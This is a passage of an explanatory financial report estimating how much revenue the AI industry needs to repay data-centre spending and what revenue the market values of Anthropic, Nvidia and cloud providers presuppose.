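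The backlog is weaker evidence than its size suggests. It includes commitments unrelated to the cloud, and a large part comes from a few labs that can pay only as long as investors keep funding them. Anthropic's commitments of $900 billion are many times its yearly revenue. Sheridan's team also leaves out about $3 trillion of commitments not yet on the companies' balance sheets, as well as the returns on the $4.14 trillion it expects the companies to spend from 2028 to 2030.

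Jim Covello, Goldman Sachs's head of global equity research, is less hopeful than some of his colleagues. In 2024 he thought returns might take 18 months to two years to appear. Two years later he said on a Goldman podcast that the industry had moved further from making money, according to Fortune (2026).

### From $200 billion to $6 trillion

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, popularised this kind of calculation in September 2023. Nvidia was then selling chips at a rate of about $50 billion a year. Cahn doubled that to cover the cost of running the chips in a data centre, then doubled it again because the companies using them would want a 50% margin. A year's chips therefore had to generate $200 billion in revenue over their lives. When he repeated the calculation in June 2024, Nvidia's sales had tripled and he got $600 billion. Nvidia's data-centre sales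 reached $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, and at that rate the same method gives $1.7 trillion for a year's chips.

Cahn's rule doesn't specify when the revenue must arrive or include a return for the time investors wait. In November 2025, JPMorgan's analysts estimated that the industry would need about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, to earn a 10% return on the investment expected through 2030.

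In two projections, the consulting firm Bain put the yearly revenue that the industry needs at four times its yearly capital spending. In September 2025 it projected $500 billion of yearly investment in data centres by 2030, which it equated with $2 trillion of yearly revenue (DataCenterNews, *AI demands could drive USD $500 billion annual data centre spend*, 2025). A year later it projected spending of $1.5 trillion a year and required revenue of $6 trillion by 2031 (Udinmwen, *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year*, 2026). This is a stricter test than the worked example's, in which five years of steady building need about $1.70 of yearly revenue for each dollar of yearly spending. Bain estimates the sales the industry needs to keep funding construction at that pace, rather than the sales that would repay equipment it has already bought.

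McGeever (2026) reports in *You Won't Believe How Much Revenue AI Titans Need To Haul In* that Bain can identify uses worth only $1.2–1.8 trillion of the $6 trillion a year, so at least $4.2 trillion would have to come from robots, autonomous systems and products that do not yet exist. Bain does not predict that revenue will reach $6 trillion.

Revenue has grown quickly since Cahn first asked his question. The six companies have collected $277 billion since 2024, more than his original $200 billion, though much of it came from chips bought later. Their $180 billion is a little over a quarter of JPMorgan's $650 billion a year, but a looser count of the industry's revenue gives a much larger sum. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, describe a comparison by Callum Williams of *The Economist* in which several independent estimates put required revenue at $2.4–3.0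 trillion a year by 2030. They call that five to six times what firms make now, which implies current revenue of roughly half a trillion dollars.

The revenue required has also risen, because the companies keep adding to their spending plans. Between the start of 2026 and September, analysts raised their forecasts of 2026 and 2027 spending by five listed cloud providers from $1.14 trillion to $1.89 trillion. Investors were already uneasy when spending was much lower. Bloomberg's *Goldman Strategists Say Big Tech’s AI Splurge Worries Investors* (2024) reported in July 2024 that Hammond's team at Goldman saw growing worry about overspending. The big technology companies had put a combined $357 billion into capital spending and research over the previous year.

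### How long chips earn money

No input matters more than a chip's useful life, which nobody knows yet. The companies write off their servers over about five or six years. Sceptics argue for three, partly because Nvidia now releases a new generation every year. An old chip may still work, but if a new one does the same job with less electricity, customers will pay less for the old one. In late 2025 some accountants were asking whether technology companies had set these periods wrongly, according to Bloomberg's *The AI Industry Is Built on a Big Unproven Assumption* (2025).

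The dispute mixes up a chip's accounting life and its economic life. The accounting life determines when the chip's cost appears in reported profits, and changing it moves no cash. Required revenue depends on the economic life, the years in which the chip earns more than it costs to run. If a company writes off a chip over six years but the chip earns for only three, the company will report good profits at first and a loss later. Anomaly Investments' *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So* estimates that companies will leave out $176 billion of depreciation between 2026 and 2028. That is almost $60 billion a year, or about a fifth of the yearly depreciation in Goldman's calculation.

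Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026) goes further and estimates that more than half of the cloud providers' 2026 spending replaces obsolete hardware instead of adding capacity. If chips last three years and account for 60% of the yearly spending in Vanguard's totals, a year's depreciation on everything the companies own would equal about a third of 2026 spending, because they bought most of the equipment so recently. Chips would have to lose their value much faster for replacement to exceed half.

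Assuming a fixed life also hides the effect of falling prices. Suppose a chip lasts the full five years, but its earnings drop by 30% a year as newer models arrive. To return 10% a year, each dollar spent on it must bring in about 45 cents in the first year, which is more than a three-year chip with steady earnings needs. A related point, central to *AI Capex Arms Race*, is that lower AI prices may attract more use but also shorten the time in which expensive hardware can earn its return.

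The best current evidence that chips have long useful lives is that they are scarce. In May, Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) projected that the chip shortage would last another 12 to 18 months, and customers who cannot get new chips will rent old ones. But the shortage only shows how well chips hold their value while demand exceeds supply. The companies have not yet had to keep a large fleet of ageing chips busy after supply caught up.

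### Margins

Revenue needed each year to repay $740 billion of spending, at a 10% return:

| Chips last | 40% cash margin | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $533 billion | $427 billion | $356 billion | $305 billion |
| 5 years | $380 billion | $304 billion | $253 billion | $217 billion |
| 6 years | $342 billion | $273 billion | $228 billion | $195 billion |

The required return matters less than chip life or margin. With five-year chips and a 60% margin, cutting the return from 10% to zero lowers the required revenue from $253 billion to $173 billion, while raising the return to 15% increases the required revenue to $300 billion.

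Cloud providers have reason to expect good margins. Goldman forecasts that token use will grow 24-fold by 2030 while the cost of producing each token falls. Morgan Stanley assumes that renting out chips brings in about $22.9 billion a year per gigawatt, roughly twice the $11.6 billion that Goldman's 15% requires, though this holds only if rental prices stay near today's level. LPL's *Beyond the Numbers* (2026) finds that an average cloud business can earn a return in the mid-teens, with revenue growing by more than 30% a year from 2025 to 2030, which would almost quadruple it.

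The labs' margins are the weak point. In 2025 Anthropic lost $1.76 for each dollar of revenue and OpenAI lost $1.60, according to Bernstein and Cummings. They also say that some large customers, such as AT&T, are moving work to free open-source models. A cloud provider can report a good margin on rent that a lab pays with its investors' money, but only while investors keep funding the lab. The labs also keep part of what customers pay. In the law-firm example, the cloud provider received $60 of the customer's $100. If all computing reached its users that way, $253 billion of cloud revenue would require end customers to spend about $420 billion.

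### Revenue and savings without an AI label

Part of the return on AI spending never appears as AI revenue. Meta, for example, rents out little computing and uses AI mostly to choose the content and advertisements people see. Goldman expects it to spend $309 billion in 2026 and 2027. Under the worked example's assumptions, that spending has to bring in about $106 billion a year, most of it presumably from advertisers, compared with Meta's total revenue of about $135 billion in 2023.

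Goldman considers advertising the most mature way to earn money from consumer AI. Outsiders can't easily check this, because nobody can observe what Meta or Google would have earned without AI. Any estimate of AI revenue therefore includes a guess about advertising, and a low guess makes the gap between spending and revenue look too wide. The revenue that companies do label as AI is also hard to add up. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* lists figures for 2025 that range from $37 billion, for American businesses' purchases of generative AI, to $1.478 trillion, for all AI spending worldwide.

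Builders can also cover some of their capital spending by cutting their own costs, and each dollar saved replaces more than a dollar of sales. A company with a 60% cash margin must sell $1.67 of computing to gain a dollar of cash, whereas a dollar saved on payroll is already a dollar of cash. If the four largest cloud providers used AI to cut their yearly costs by $30 billion, they would need $50 billion less in yearly sales at that margin. Savings at their customers help only if the customers spend some of the money on AI. Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI's scaling trend* (2025) projects that the industry will still be $800 billion a year short in 2030 after counting such savings.

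### Spending to keep what one has

All these calculations assume that a company builds to earn new revenue, but it may also build to avoid losing the revenue it has. KPMG (2025) describes the cloud providers as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two search companies each make $100 billion a year in profit and can each spend $30 billion a year on AI. If only one spends, it takes $40 billion of profit from the other, so it ends with $110 billion and its rival with $60 billion. If both spend, each ends with $70 billion. Each company does better by spending, whatever the other does, so both spend even if they expect AI to bring in no new revenue overall. Together they end up $60 billion a year poorer than if neither had spent.

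If much of the real spending is like this, then $740 billion of it shows only that managers expect to lose more by not spending, not that they forecast $253 billion a year in new sales. Keeping a customer is worth as much to one company as winning one, but the industry's shareholders as a whole only keep profits they already had, and they have paid for the chips as well. Defensive spending can therefore make sense for every company that does it and still earn its investors a poor return.

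The motive to defend an existing business also weakens as spending grows, since no company will pay more to protect a business than it is worth. Fortune (2025) quotes an investor who expects the largest companies eventually either to borrow heavily to keep buying chips or to give up and write off what they have spent. Companies that mainly rent out AI computing have no older profits to protect, so they need the new revenue. CoreWeave, the largest listed company of that kind, lost more than 38% of its market value in the month to 23 October, according to *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (Khanna, 2026).

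## The revenue that market values presuppose

Implied revenue is the future revenue that a market value presupposes, given a discount rate, a profit margin and a time horizon. Required revenue is only what companies need to recover the cost of equipment they have bought or plan to buy. A share price also reflects what investors hope the company will do after that, so it can presuppose far more revenue than the company needs to pay for its data centres.

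### One lab, ten years ahead

Anthropic ended its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, with a market value of about $1.75 trillion. Suppose an investor buys at that price, plans to sell in ten years, and wants a return of 12% a year because the company is young and risky. If Anthropic pays no dividends before then, the whole return has to come from a rise in the share price.

- The market value must grow by 12% a year for ten years, which takes it to $5.44 trillion in 2036.
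- If buyers in 2036 pay $25 for each dollar of yearly profit, Anthropic must earn $217 billion that year.
- If Anthropic keeps 25 cents of each dollar of sales after all costs and taxes, it must sell $870 billion.

In general:

Implied revenue = V × (1 + r)ⁿ ÷ (k × m)

Here V is today's market value, r the required return, n the number of years, k the final price as a multiple of profit, and m the net margin.

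Revenue of $870 billion is about thirteen times Anthropic's run rate in the second quarter of 2026, so sales would have to grow by almost 30% a year for ten years to reach it. Anthropic recently grew much faster, with revenue in the first nine months of 2026 about thirteen times that of the same months of 2025. But growth usually slows as a company gets larger, and Anthropic still has to turn an operating loss into a 25% margin.

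The answer moves a long way with the required return and the margin. For the same $1.75 trillion, the yearly revenue needed in 2036 is:

| Required return | 20% net margin | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $908 billion | $726 billion | $605 billion |
| 12% | $1,087 billion | $870 billion | $725 billion |
| 15% | $1,416 billion | $1,133 billion | $944 billion |

The final multiple of 25 is itself a forecast. Under the constant-growth formula, a company that pays out all its profit and sells for 25 times next year's profit has a discount rate four percentage points above its growth rate. An investor who still wanted a 12% return in 2036 would have to expect profit to grow 8% a year forever. More plausibly, investors would by then regard Anthropic as a mature business, accept 9% and expect 5% growth. If they paid only 15 times profit, Anthropic would need $1.45 trillion of revenue.

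The required revenue also depends on how long the investor plans to hold. An investor who expects to sell after five years at 25 times profit needs revenue to reach only $493 billion, but by 2031, which means growth of about 50% a year.

The choice of starting value matters less than it seems. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, uses the same closing price but gets a value of $1.3 trillion, for which the formula gives $646 billion of revenue. Singh (2026), in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, found two valuations in the prospectus even before the sale. The lower figures use a smaller share count, which leaves out shares that people are still owed. Once they receive those shares, the profit has to be spread over about a third more shares, and the implied revenue returns to $870 billion.

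Even the larger share count leaves out shares that Anthropic has not yet promised to anyone. Our investor earns 12% a year only if the share price triples by 2036. If the number of shares grows by 2% a year, it will be 22% higher by then, so the company must be worth $6.6 trillion and have about $1.06 trillion in revenue. Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares in its offering, or roughly 5% of the total, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic to Debut on Wall Street with $1.5 Trillion Valuation* (2026). It has also promised to pay about $900 billion for computing. If it raised half of that by selling shares at the first-day price, the share count would rise by about a quarter. The money would buy the computing that produces the revenue, but today's shareholders would own a smaller part of the company.

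### Nvidia's share price in 2024 and now

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made a calculation of this kind in 2024, when no major lab had a public share price. He started from Nvidia and used it to estimate sales of AI software.

Todd first asked how much Nvidia's profits would have to rise, relative to those of other companies, to justify its higher price per dollar of profit. This meant he didn't have to choose a discount rate for the whole market, but he did have to assume that Nvidia was about as risky as other companies. To estimate the size of the AI chip market over time, he then assumed that revenue would grow by about 35% a year, its average over the previous five years, and checked the result against analysts' forecasts.

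Todd next estimated how much revenue the chips' owners would need. If a chip lasts four years, $100 billion of chips must bring in $25 billion a year, plus enough to cover other hardware, electricity and a profit. Finally, he estimated the value to users, meaning the most they would be willing to pay. He concluded that investors expected AI software to create trillions of dollars of value a year, a couple of per cent of world output, but did not expect AI to automate most of the economy.

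A reader objected that nobody can derive revenue, or the shape of its growth, from a share price. Todd's conclusion depended on a margin, a date, a level of risk and a chip life, and many other combinations would fit the same price. At most, the reader argued, the scenario was consistent with the price. Todd largely agreed, replying that a price reflects the present value of profits and gives information about revenue only with an assumed margin. He softened his wording but maintained that the broad conclusion held under reasonable changes in the assumptions. For example, Nvidia's margin was already so high that it was more likely to fall, and a lower margin would require an even larger chip market.

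Nvidia's revenue soon grew faster than he had assumed. It doubled in the year to October 2026, whereas at 35% a year it would have taken more than two years. Wang and Chen put revenue for the first quarter of that fiscal year at $81.6 billion. Two quarters later it was $115.8 billion, 42% higher.

Nvidia's current price shows how strong the objection is. The company was worth $3.5 trillion on 19 November, about 13 times its latest quarterly profit multiplied up to a year, which comes to $261 billion. Suppose investors want 12% and Nvidia pays out everything it earns. Then two quite different futures justify the price:

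- Profit grows by about 4% a year for ever.
- Profit jumps by 60% within a year, to about $418 billion, and never grows again.

Nvidia's forecast for its next fiscal year comes to roughly $740 billion of revenue, about 60% above the annualized revenue of its latest quarter. An investor who believed the forecast and expected no growth afterwards could therefore find the shares fairly priced. With or without further growth, the revenue needed is uncertain because it depends on the profit margin. At Nvidia's current margin of 56%, a profit of $418 billion takes about $740 billion of sales, but at a margin of 30% it would take $1.4 trillion.

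### The AI part of a larger company

Much of the value of Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon comes from office software, advertising or shopping, so their share prices don't directly show how much AI revenue investors expect. The usual method is to value those businesses separately and treat the remainder as the value of AI.

A modest error in valuing a company's large, well-understood older businesses causes a much larger proportional error in the value left for AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cloud provider is worth $3 trillion and earns $100 billion a year in profit from its older businesses. If similar businesses without AI sell for 20 times profit, the older businesses are worth $2 trillion and AI accounts for the other $1 trillion. With the assumptions of the Anthropic example, that implies $497 billion of AI revenue in 2036. At 25 times profit, the older businesses are worth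 $2.5 trillion, and both the AI part and its implied revenue fall by half. At 30 times profit, the older businesses account for the full $3 trillion.

An analyst can instead start from the rise in value since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the same company was worth $1.5 trillion then and ordinary shares have since gained 50%, about $750 billion of its rise might have happened without AI, and the analyst attributes the other $750 billion to AI. This method doesn't require choosing a multiple, but the result depends on the starting date and on which shares count as ordinary.

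Neither method can fully separate the two parts, because AI has changed the older businesses. It helps Meta choose advertisements and brings Amazon customers who then buy ordinary storage. It also threatens Google's search engine, so that business might be worth less today if Google had built no AI. The older businesses' profits are also hard to isolate, because a company's reported profit is what remains after subtracting depreciation on AI equipment, among other costs. An analyst who forgets to add that depreciation back will undervalue the older businesses and attribute too much of the company's value to AI.

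### Goldman Sachs's 19 trillion and 8 trillion

In November 2025 Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang of Goldman Sachs avoided much of this difficulty by comparing all AI-related companies with the whole American economy. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom*, reports that these companies had gained more than $19 trillion in value since ChatGPT appeared, including almost $1 trillion for the three largest private labs. The analysts compared this gain with a baseline of $8 trillion, the present value of the extra capital income that AI would bring to the American economy. Capital income is the part of output that goes to the owners of businesses rather than to workers.

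*Is the market overestimating AI?* (Zhao, 2025) sets the most that share prices should rise because of AI equal to the present value of the extra profits AI generates. The bank's economists expect AI to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years, which would leave American output roughly 15% higher than it would otherwise have been. If displaced workers find other jobs and profits keep their usual share of output, profits would also be about 15% higher, permanently.

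The rise should be smaller than 15%, because profits take ten years to reach their higher level. If the discount rate is four percentage points above the normal growth rate of profits, and profits gain an extra 1.5% of their normal level each year until they are 15% above it, the whole stream of profits is worth about 12.7% more today.

The $8 trillion figure first appeared a month earlier in "The AI Spending Boom Is Not Too Big", a note by the bank's economist Joseph Briggs, according to Fortune (2025). Briggs used it to argue that the spending on data centres was affordable. eWeek's *AI Boom Barely Begun, Goldman Sachs Says* reports that the bank expected AI to add $20 trillion to the American economy, so most of the gain would go to workers. In November Wilson and Chang used the $8 trillion as a limit on share prices. The two uses are compatible, since AI can earn back the cost of its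 data centres and still earn less than shareholders have paid.

The bank gave a range of $5–19 trillion around its baseline, depending on how quickly companies adopt AI and how much it raises productivity. The rise in market value was therefore at the top of the range. Chipmakers and private labs, whose gains are the easiest to attribute to AI, had alone already gained more than $8 trillion.

Wilson and Chang had several reasons for not calling this a bubble. Markets are supposed to price in gains before they arrive, and part of the rise had nothing to do with AI. The baseline also left out profits earned abroad, new sources of profit and any breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can (investingLive, 2025). The omission of foreign profits is serious because American companies sell AI all over the world.

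The analysts also warned that investors could overpay by adding up the hopes of every company, or by treating the first years of high profit as permanent when competitors usually arrive and drive prices down. They noted that investors overpaid for real innovations in the 1920s and the 1990s.

### The same estimate in June 2026

Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (2026) puts the rise in the value of AI-related companies since November 2022 at about $27 trillion and the baseline at about $9 trillion, a ratio of 3, up from 2.4 seven months earlier.

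Wilson and Chang then tried to close the gap from both sides. On the market's side, companies with no connection to AI had also gained value, and late 2022 was close to a low point for American shares. Allowing for both takes several trillion dollars off the total. The analysts then separated the part of the gains due to AI, roughly as one would for a single cloud provider. 赵 reports that the companies closest to pure AI had gained about $14 trillion. Adding a quarter of the gains of all other AI-related companies brings the total to about $17 trillion. The choice of a quarter is a judgement, and counting half would give more than $20 trillion. AI had also reduced the value of some companies whose business it threatens. These losses should be subtracted from the gains, but the analysts thought they were too small to matter yet.

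The analysts also made their assumptions about the economy more generous. According to *高盛：AI繁荣的虚实* (2026), a summary of their note on the Chinese news site Sina, they let American companies take half of the gains from AI abroad, raised the owners' share of the gains from 42% to 60%, and assumed faster adoption and larger productivity gains. If the estimate rises in proportion, the higher owners' share alone raises it from $9 trillion to about $13 trillion, still short of both $14 trillion and $17 trillion. Reaching those figures usually requires several of the generous assumptions to hold at once. A lower discount rate would also help, but the analysts warned that people have often used that argument to excuse prices that were too high.

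They found the higher owners' share the most believable of these assumptions, because chipmakers and cloud providers have been earning unusually high profits. Those profits have kept the shares from looking expensive, since analysts' earnings forecasts rose along with share prices in 2026 and the price per dollar of expected profit did not rise. But the building boom produces a large part of the profits, and Wilson and Chang think investors may overestimate how well those profits will hold up after the next two or three years. They call the danger an "earnings bubble", in which the price is reasonable for the profit but the profit is temporary. Nvidia, priced at 13 times its latest profit, could be an example. Commodity producers also tend to look cheap at the top of a boom, when their profits are highest.

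A second team at the bank reached a similar view. *Goldman: The real AI risk is an earnings bubble, not valuations* reports that strategists led by Oppenheimer used a dividend formula with a single growth rate to estimate the growth implied by technology companies' share prices. Implied growth was below its peak in the dot-com boom, while ten-year profit growth was far higher than it had been at that peak. The formula suggests that prices are reasonable if one accepts the profits as a starting point, but the same would be true in an earnings bubble.

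The $27 trillion figure is now out of date. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that American share indexes stood at seven-month lows on 19 November, well below their summer level, and that Nvidia alone had lost about $1.4 trillion in three weeks. The Irish Times, in *ChatGPT turns four* (2026), describes the sell-off as only one sign of a wider reassessment of AI as an investment. Labs, however, have risen in value, and Anthropic alone is worth nearly twice as much as the three largest private labs together were a year earlier. Even if the total rise had shrunk by a third, it would be $18 trillion, twice the baseline.

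### Average and most likely outcomes

A fair price reflects the probability-weighted average of the outcomes investors think possible. That average can be far above the most likely outcome, because a company's revenue can rise many times over but can't fall below zero.

Suppose investors see three possible results for Anthropic in 2036, with the same margin, final multiple and required return of 12% as before:

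| Revenue in 2036 | Probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 50% | $100 billion |
| $800 billion | 40% | $320 billion |
| $4.5 trillion | 10% | $450 billion |
| Average | | $870 billion |

The average, $870 billion, is exactly the revenue that a value of $1.75 trillion presupposes, so the price is fair. But the most likely revenue is less than a quarter of that. With that revenue, Anthropic would be worth $1.25 trillion in 2036, and today's buyer would lose 29% over ten years. More than half of the average comes from an outcome that investors think has a one in ten chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a typical shareholder expects.

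Uncertainty about growth has the same effect even without a dramatic scenario, as it does in the constant-growth formula. If Anthropic's revenue grows by 30% a year from its run rate of $65 billion, it reaches $896 billion after ten years. If growth is equally likely to be 20% or 40%, revenue reaches either $402 billion or $1.88 trillion, an average of $1.14 trillion. The average growth rate is still 30%, but the average revenue is 27% higher. Wang and Chen add a related reason for high prices, the value of growth options. A company can expand if a product succeeds and stop spending if it fails, which limits its losses.

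Part of the gap in Goldman's estimate may arise this way, since the bank's range extends much further above the baseline than below it. If $5 trillion, $8 trillion and $19 trillion were equally likely, the average would be $10.7 trillion, which is not enough to justify a rise of $19 trillion. The possibility of a breakthrough that the bank left out could justify it. If such a breakthrough had a 10% chance of happening, it would need to be worth about $89 trillion to American shareholders to lift the average from $9 trillion to $17 trillion.

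The weakness of this argument is that a small chance of a large enough payoff can justify almost any price, and it may take years to show that the chance was too small. The payoff also has to reach current shareholders. Even an extraordinary technology could instead enrich customers, later competitors or governments, and a company that issues many new shares would leave its early owners with less. Investors also consider risk, not just the average payoff. Most want a higher return for risk they cannot diversify away, although some may accept a lower return on shares that would pay off if AI took their jobs.

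### Why a price tests two things at once

In 2014 the economist Eugene Fama restated the point that any test of whether a price is right also tests the return the analyst thinks investors should demand. If the price is inconsistent with that return, either may be wrong, and it's impossible to tell which from the price. This "joint-test problem" affects every calculation that works backward from a price, and Wang and Chen apply it to AI shares.

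Recent changes in AI share prices are ambiguous in this way. In the two weeks after its first day of trading, Anthropic's value rose from about $1.75 trillion to nearly $2.2 trillion. With the other assumptions unchanged, investors may have raised their forecast of 2036 revenue from $870 billion to $1.09 trillion, or they may have kept the forecast and accepted a return of 9.5% a year instead of 12%. Nvidia's value fell by 29% in three weeks, which could mean that investors now expect 29% less profit in 2036, or that they want a return of about 16% a year for the same profit. Estimating future revenue from either price requires choosing a discount rate, and changing that rate by a few percentage points affects the value as much as changing the revenue by a quarter.

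Buyers may also pay part of a price only because they expect to resell, and that part reflects no revenue. In the standard theory that Wang and Chen set out, this bubble component can persist among rational buyers as long as they expect it to grow at the return they demand. If it made up $500 billion of Anthropic's $1.75 trillion valuation, the backward calculation would overstate implied yearly sales by about $250 billion.

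Because no single test can separate these explanations, Wang and Chen propose tracking the gap between the price and an estimate of fundamental value over time. A large gap proves little by itself, but they consider it stronger evidence of a bubble if it persists and grows while prices accelerate, enthusiasm is extreme and customers' payments remain weak. Goldman's estimate of the gap grew between November 2025 and June 2026, and chip shares rose very fast that spring. Customers' payments fit the pattern less well, because Anthropic's revenue has grown so quickly.

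## Whether the layers' expectations can all be true

Adding together the revenues of labs, cloud providers and chipmakers can count one customer's dollar three times, because a lab's computing bill is revenue for a cloud provider, whose capital spending is revenue for a chipmaker.

The three layers' current revenues add up to almost $750 billion a year. Nvidia's data-centre sales are about $430 billion a year at its latest quarter's rate. The six cloud providers that Bernstein and Cummings studied take in about $180 billion of AI revenue this year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion over a year (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI's run rate is about $50 billion, but *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners in its revenue and OpenAI does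 not. Investors who adjusted for this had been using about $70 billion for OpenAI, which is the better figure here because customers pay the fuller amount.

Catalyst counts the customers' money only once. Its estimate starts with the labs' revenue, adds what application companies charge their users, and subtracts the roughly $25 billion those companies pay the labs to use their models. In July this gave $116–140 billion a year. Updating only the Anthropic and OpenAI figures raises the estimate to about $180–205 billion, roughly a quarter of the sum of the layers.

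### Whether today's payments fit together

Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data-centre equipment to the largest cloud companies in the quarter to 25 October. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent $210 billion on capital investment between July and September, so Nvidia's share was a little under 30%. If 60% of the spending went on chips and related equipment, Nvidia received about half of that. The other half would have to cover memory, servers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which seems plausible.

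Nvidia's other data-centre sales, $47.5 billion in the same quarter, went to smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses, most of which are not included in the big cloud providers' totals. Catalyst estimates that specialised AI clouds raised about $55 billion from venture and private investors from 2024 to 2026, only slightly more than Nvidia sold to this whole group in that one quarter. Many of these buyers must be borrowing heavily.

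Next year's plans are also consistent with each other. Nvidia's growth forecast implies about $690 billion of data-centre sales in its next fiscal year. If the largest cloud companies kept buying 56% of that, they would pay Nvidia about $385 billion, roughly a quarter of the $1.5 trillion that TrendForce expects nine providers to spend in 2027. Smaller buyers would have to spend the other $300 billion, compared with $190 billion a year at the latest quarter's rate.

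The labs' bills are also small enough to fit within cloud revenue. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58% of its revenue, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). A year earlier, quarterly cloud revenue was $33.0 billion at Amazon and $15.2 billion at Google. Amazon's has grown since and Google's has more than doubled, so the two must now take in at least $63 billion a quarter, over six times Anthropic's bill. OpenAI does not publish its computing bill. If that bill equals its entire $50 billion run rate, the two labs together pay about $90 billion a year. That is about half of the cloud providers' AI revenue and a little over a tenth of the $840 billion a year that the four largest providers are spending.

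### Turning each layer's revenue into end revenue

A lab's revenue counts one for one as end revenue. To convert cloud revenue, divide it by the share of the customer's dollar that the lab passes on, which is about 60 cents at present. Chip sales take three steps, starting here from $1 of chip sales a year:

1. Chips and related equipment make up about 60% of capital spending, so $1 of chips goes with $1.67 of spending.
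2. After five years of steady building, each dollar of yearly spending needs $1.71 of yearly cloud revenue to repay it, if chips last five years, buildings last twenty, funders want 10% and the cash margin is 60%. The $1.67 therefore needs $2.85.
3. If the lab passes on 60 cents of each dollar, customers must pay it $4.75.

A business that rents chips directly from a cloud provider skips the third step, which makes the figure $2.85. If Nvidia's data-centre sales stay at their present $430 billion a year for five years, the full chain requires about $2 trillion of end revenue a year, roughly ten times what customers pay now.

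The same steps can convert the revenue that share prices presuppose. The table uses market values on 19 November 2026 and the backward calculation of the previous section, with a 12% required return, a sale after ten years and a final price of 25 times profit. It also assumes that:

- Nvidia stands for all chipmakers, keeps its 56% net margin, and makes 93% of its sales to data centres.
- Nvidia goes on returning 3.2% of its value to shareholders each year, as it did in the latest quarter, so its total market value has to grow by only 8.8% a year. The other companies return nothing.
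- AI accounts for a third of the combined value of Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, and earns a 25% net margin.
- OpenAI is worth the same multiple of its run rate as Anthropic, and both reach a 25% net margin.

| Layer | Market value counted | Revenue presupposed in 2036 | End revenue if labs pass on 60 cents | End revenue if labs pass on 45 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $3.5 trillion | $0.54 trillion from data centres | $2.6 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
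| Cloud providers | $3.3 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $3.6 trillion |
| Labs | $3.0 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion |

The three amounts in each end-revenue column are estimates of the same money, so adding them would double count it again. All three layers' expectations would be met if end revenue reached $2.7 trillion and other labs, or the cloud providers' own products, collected about $1.2 trillion of it. That would require end revenue to grow about 30% a year for ten years.

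The 60-cent column, however, is hard to reconcile with labs keeping 25 cents of each dollar of revenue after tax. A lab needs about 32 cents before tax to do that, so if it spends 60 cents on computing, it has eight cents left for staff, sales and everything else. Anthropic spent about 45 cents on those in the third quarter, including some large non-cash charges. The labs' shareholders therefore need the computing share to fall. If it falls to 45 cents, customers must spend more for each dollar of cloud revenue, and supporting the chipmakers' and cloud providers' valuations takes around $3.5 trillion of customer spending instead of $2.7 trillion.

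The cloud row is the least certain because nobody can observe how much of Microsoft's value comes from AI. At 60 cents, the row requires $2.0 trillion if the fraction is a quarter and $4.1 trillion if it is half. Nvidia's row changes with its share price, which fell by more than 11% the next day, according to *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”* (Tangermann, 2026).

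### Spending that continues and cash flow that recovers

Nvidia's share price implies that its total revenue in 2036 will be only a quarter above its present rate. It also implies that cloud providers will still be buying chips on today's scale in ten years. Those providers' shareholders have seen free cash flow at the four largest buyers fall from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and the simplest way to restore it would be to buy fewer chips.

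Both groups can be right only if AI revenue grows enough to pay for the spending. AI pays for its own construction when the cash from AI revenue equals capital spending:

m × R = K

Here m is the cash margin, R is the cloud providers' AI revenue and K is yearly capital spending. A 60% margin on $180 billion of revenue gives $108 billion in cash, about 15% of the $740 billion that the four largest companies plan to spend in 2026. That share is overstated because the revenue belongs to six companies, though the $740 billion also includes warehouses unrelated to AI, which lowers the share. The companies pay for the rest with income from advertising, shopping and software, and increasingly with borrowed money.

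Spending is 6.85 times the cash that AI brings in. If spending grows by g a year, AI revenue must grow by h a year to close the gap in T years, where:

h = (1 + g) × 6.85^(1/T) − 1

| Years until AI pays for its own construction | Spending stays flat | Spending grows 10% a year | Spending grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 109% | 128% |
| 5 | 47% | 62% | 76% |
| 10 | 21% | 33% | 45% |

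The percentages are how fast AI revenue must grow each year. If the labs keep passing on the same share of each dollar, end revenue must grow at the same rate. Balance in five years would require customers to pay about $2.1 trillion in 2031 if spending stays flat, $3.3 trillion if it grows 10% a year, and $5.1 trillion if it grows 20%.

Recent growth has been faster than most of these rates. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone, down from 144% in the second (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's revenue barely moved between the end of September and the end of November. Growth of 62% a year for five years multiplies revenue by eleven, and few companies have done that from a base of $180 billion.

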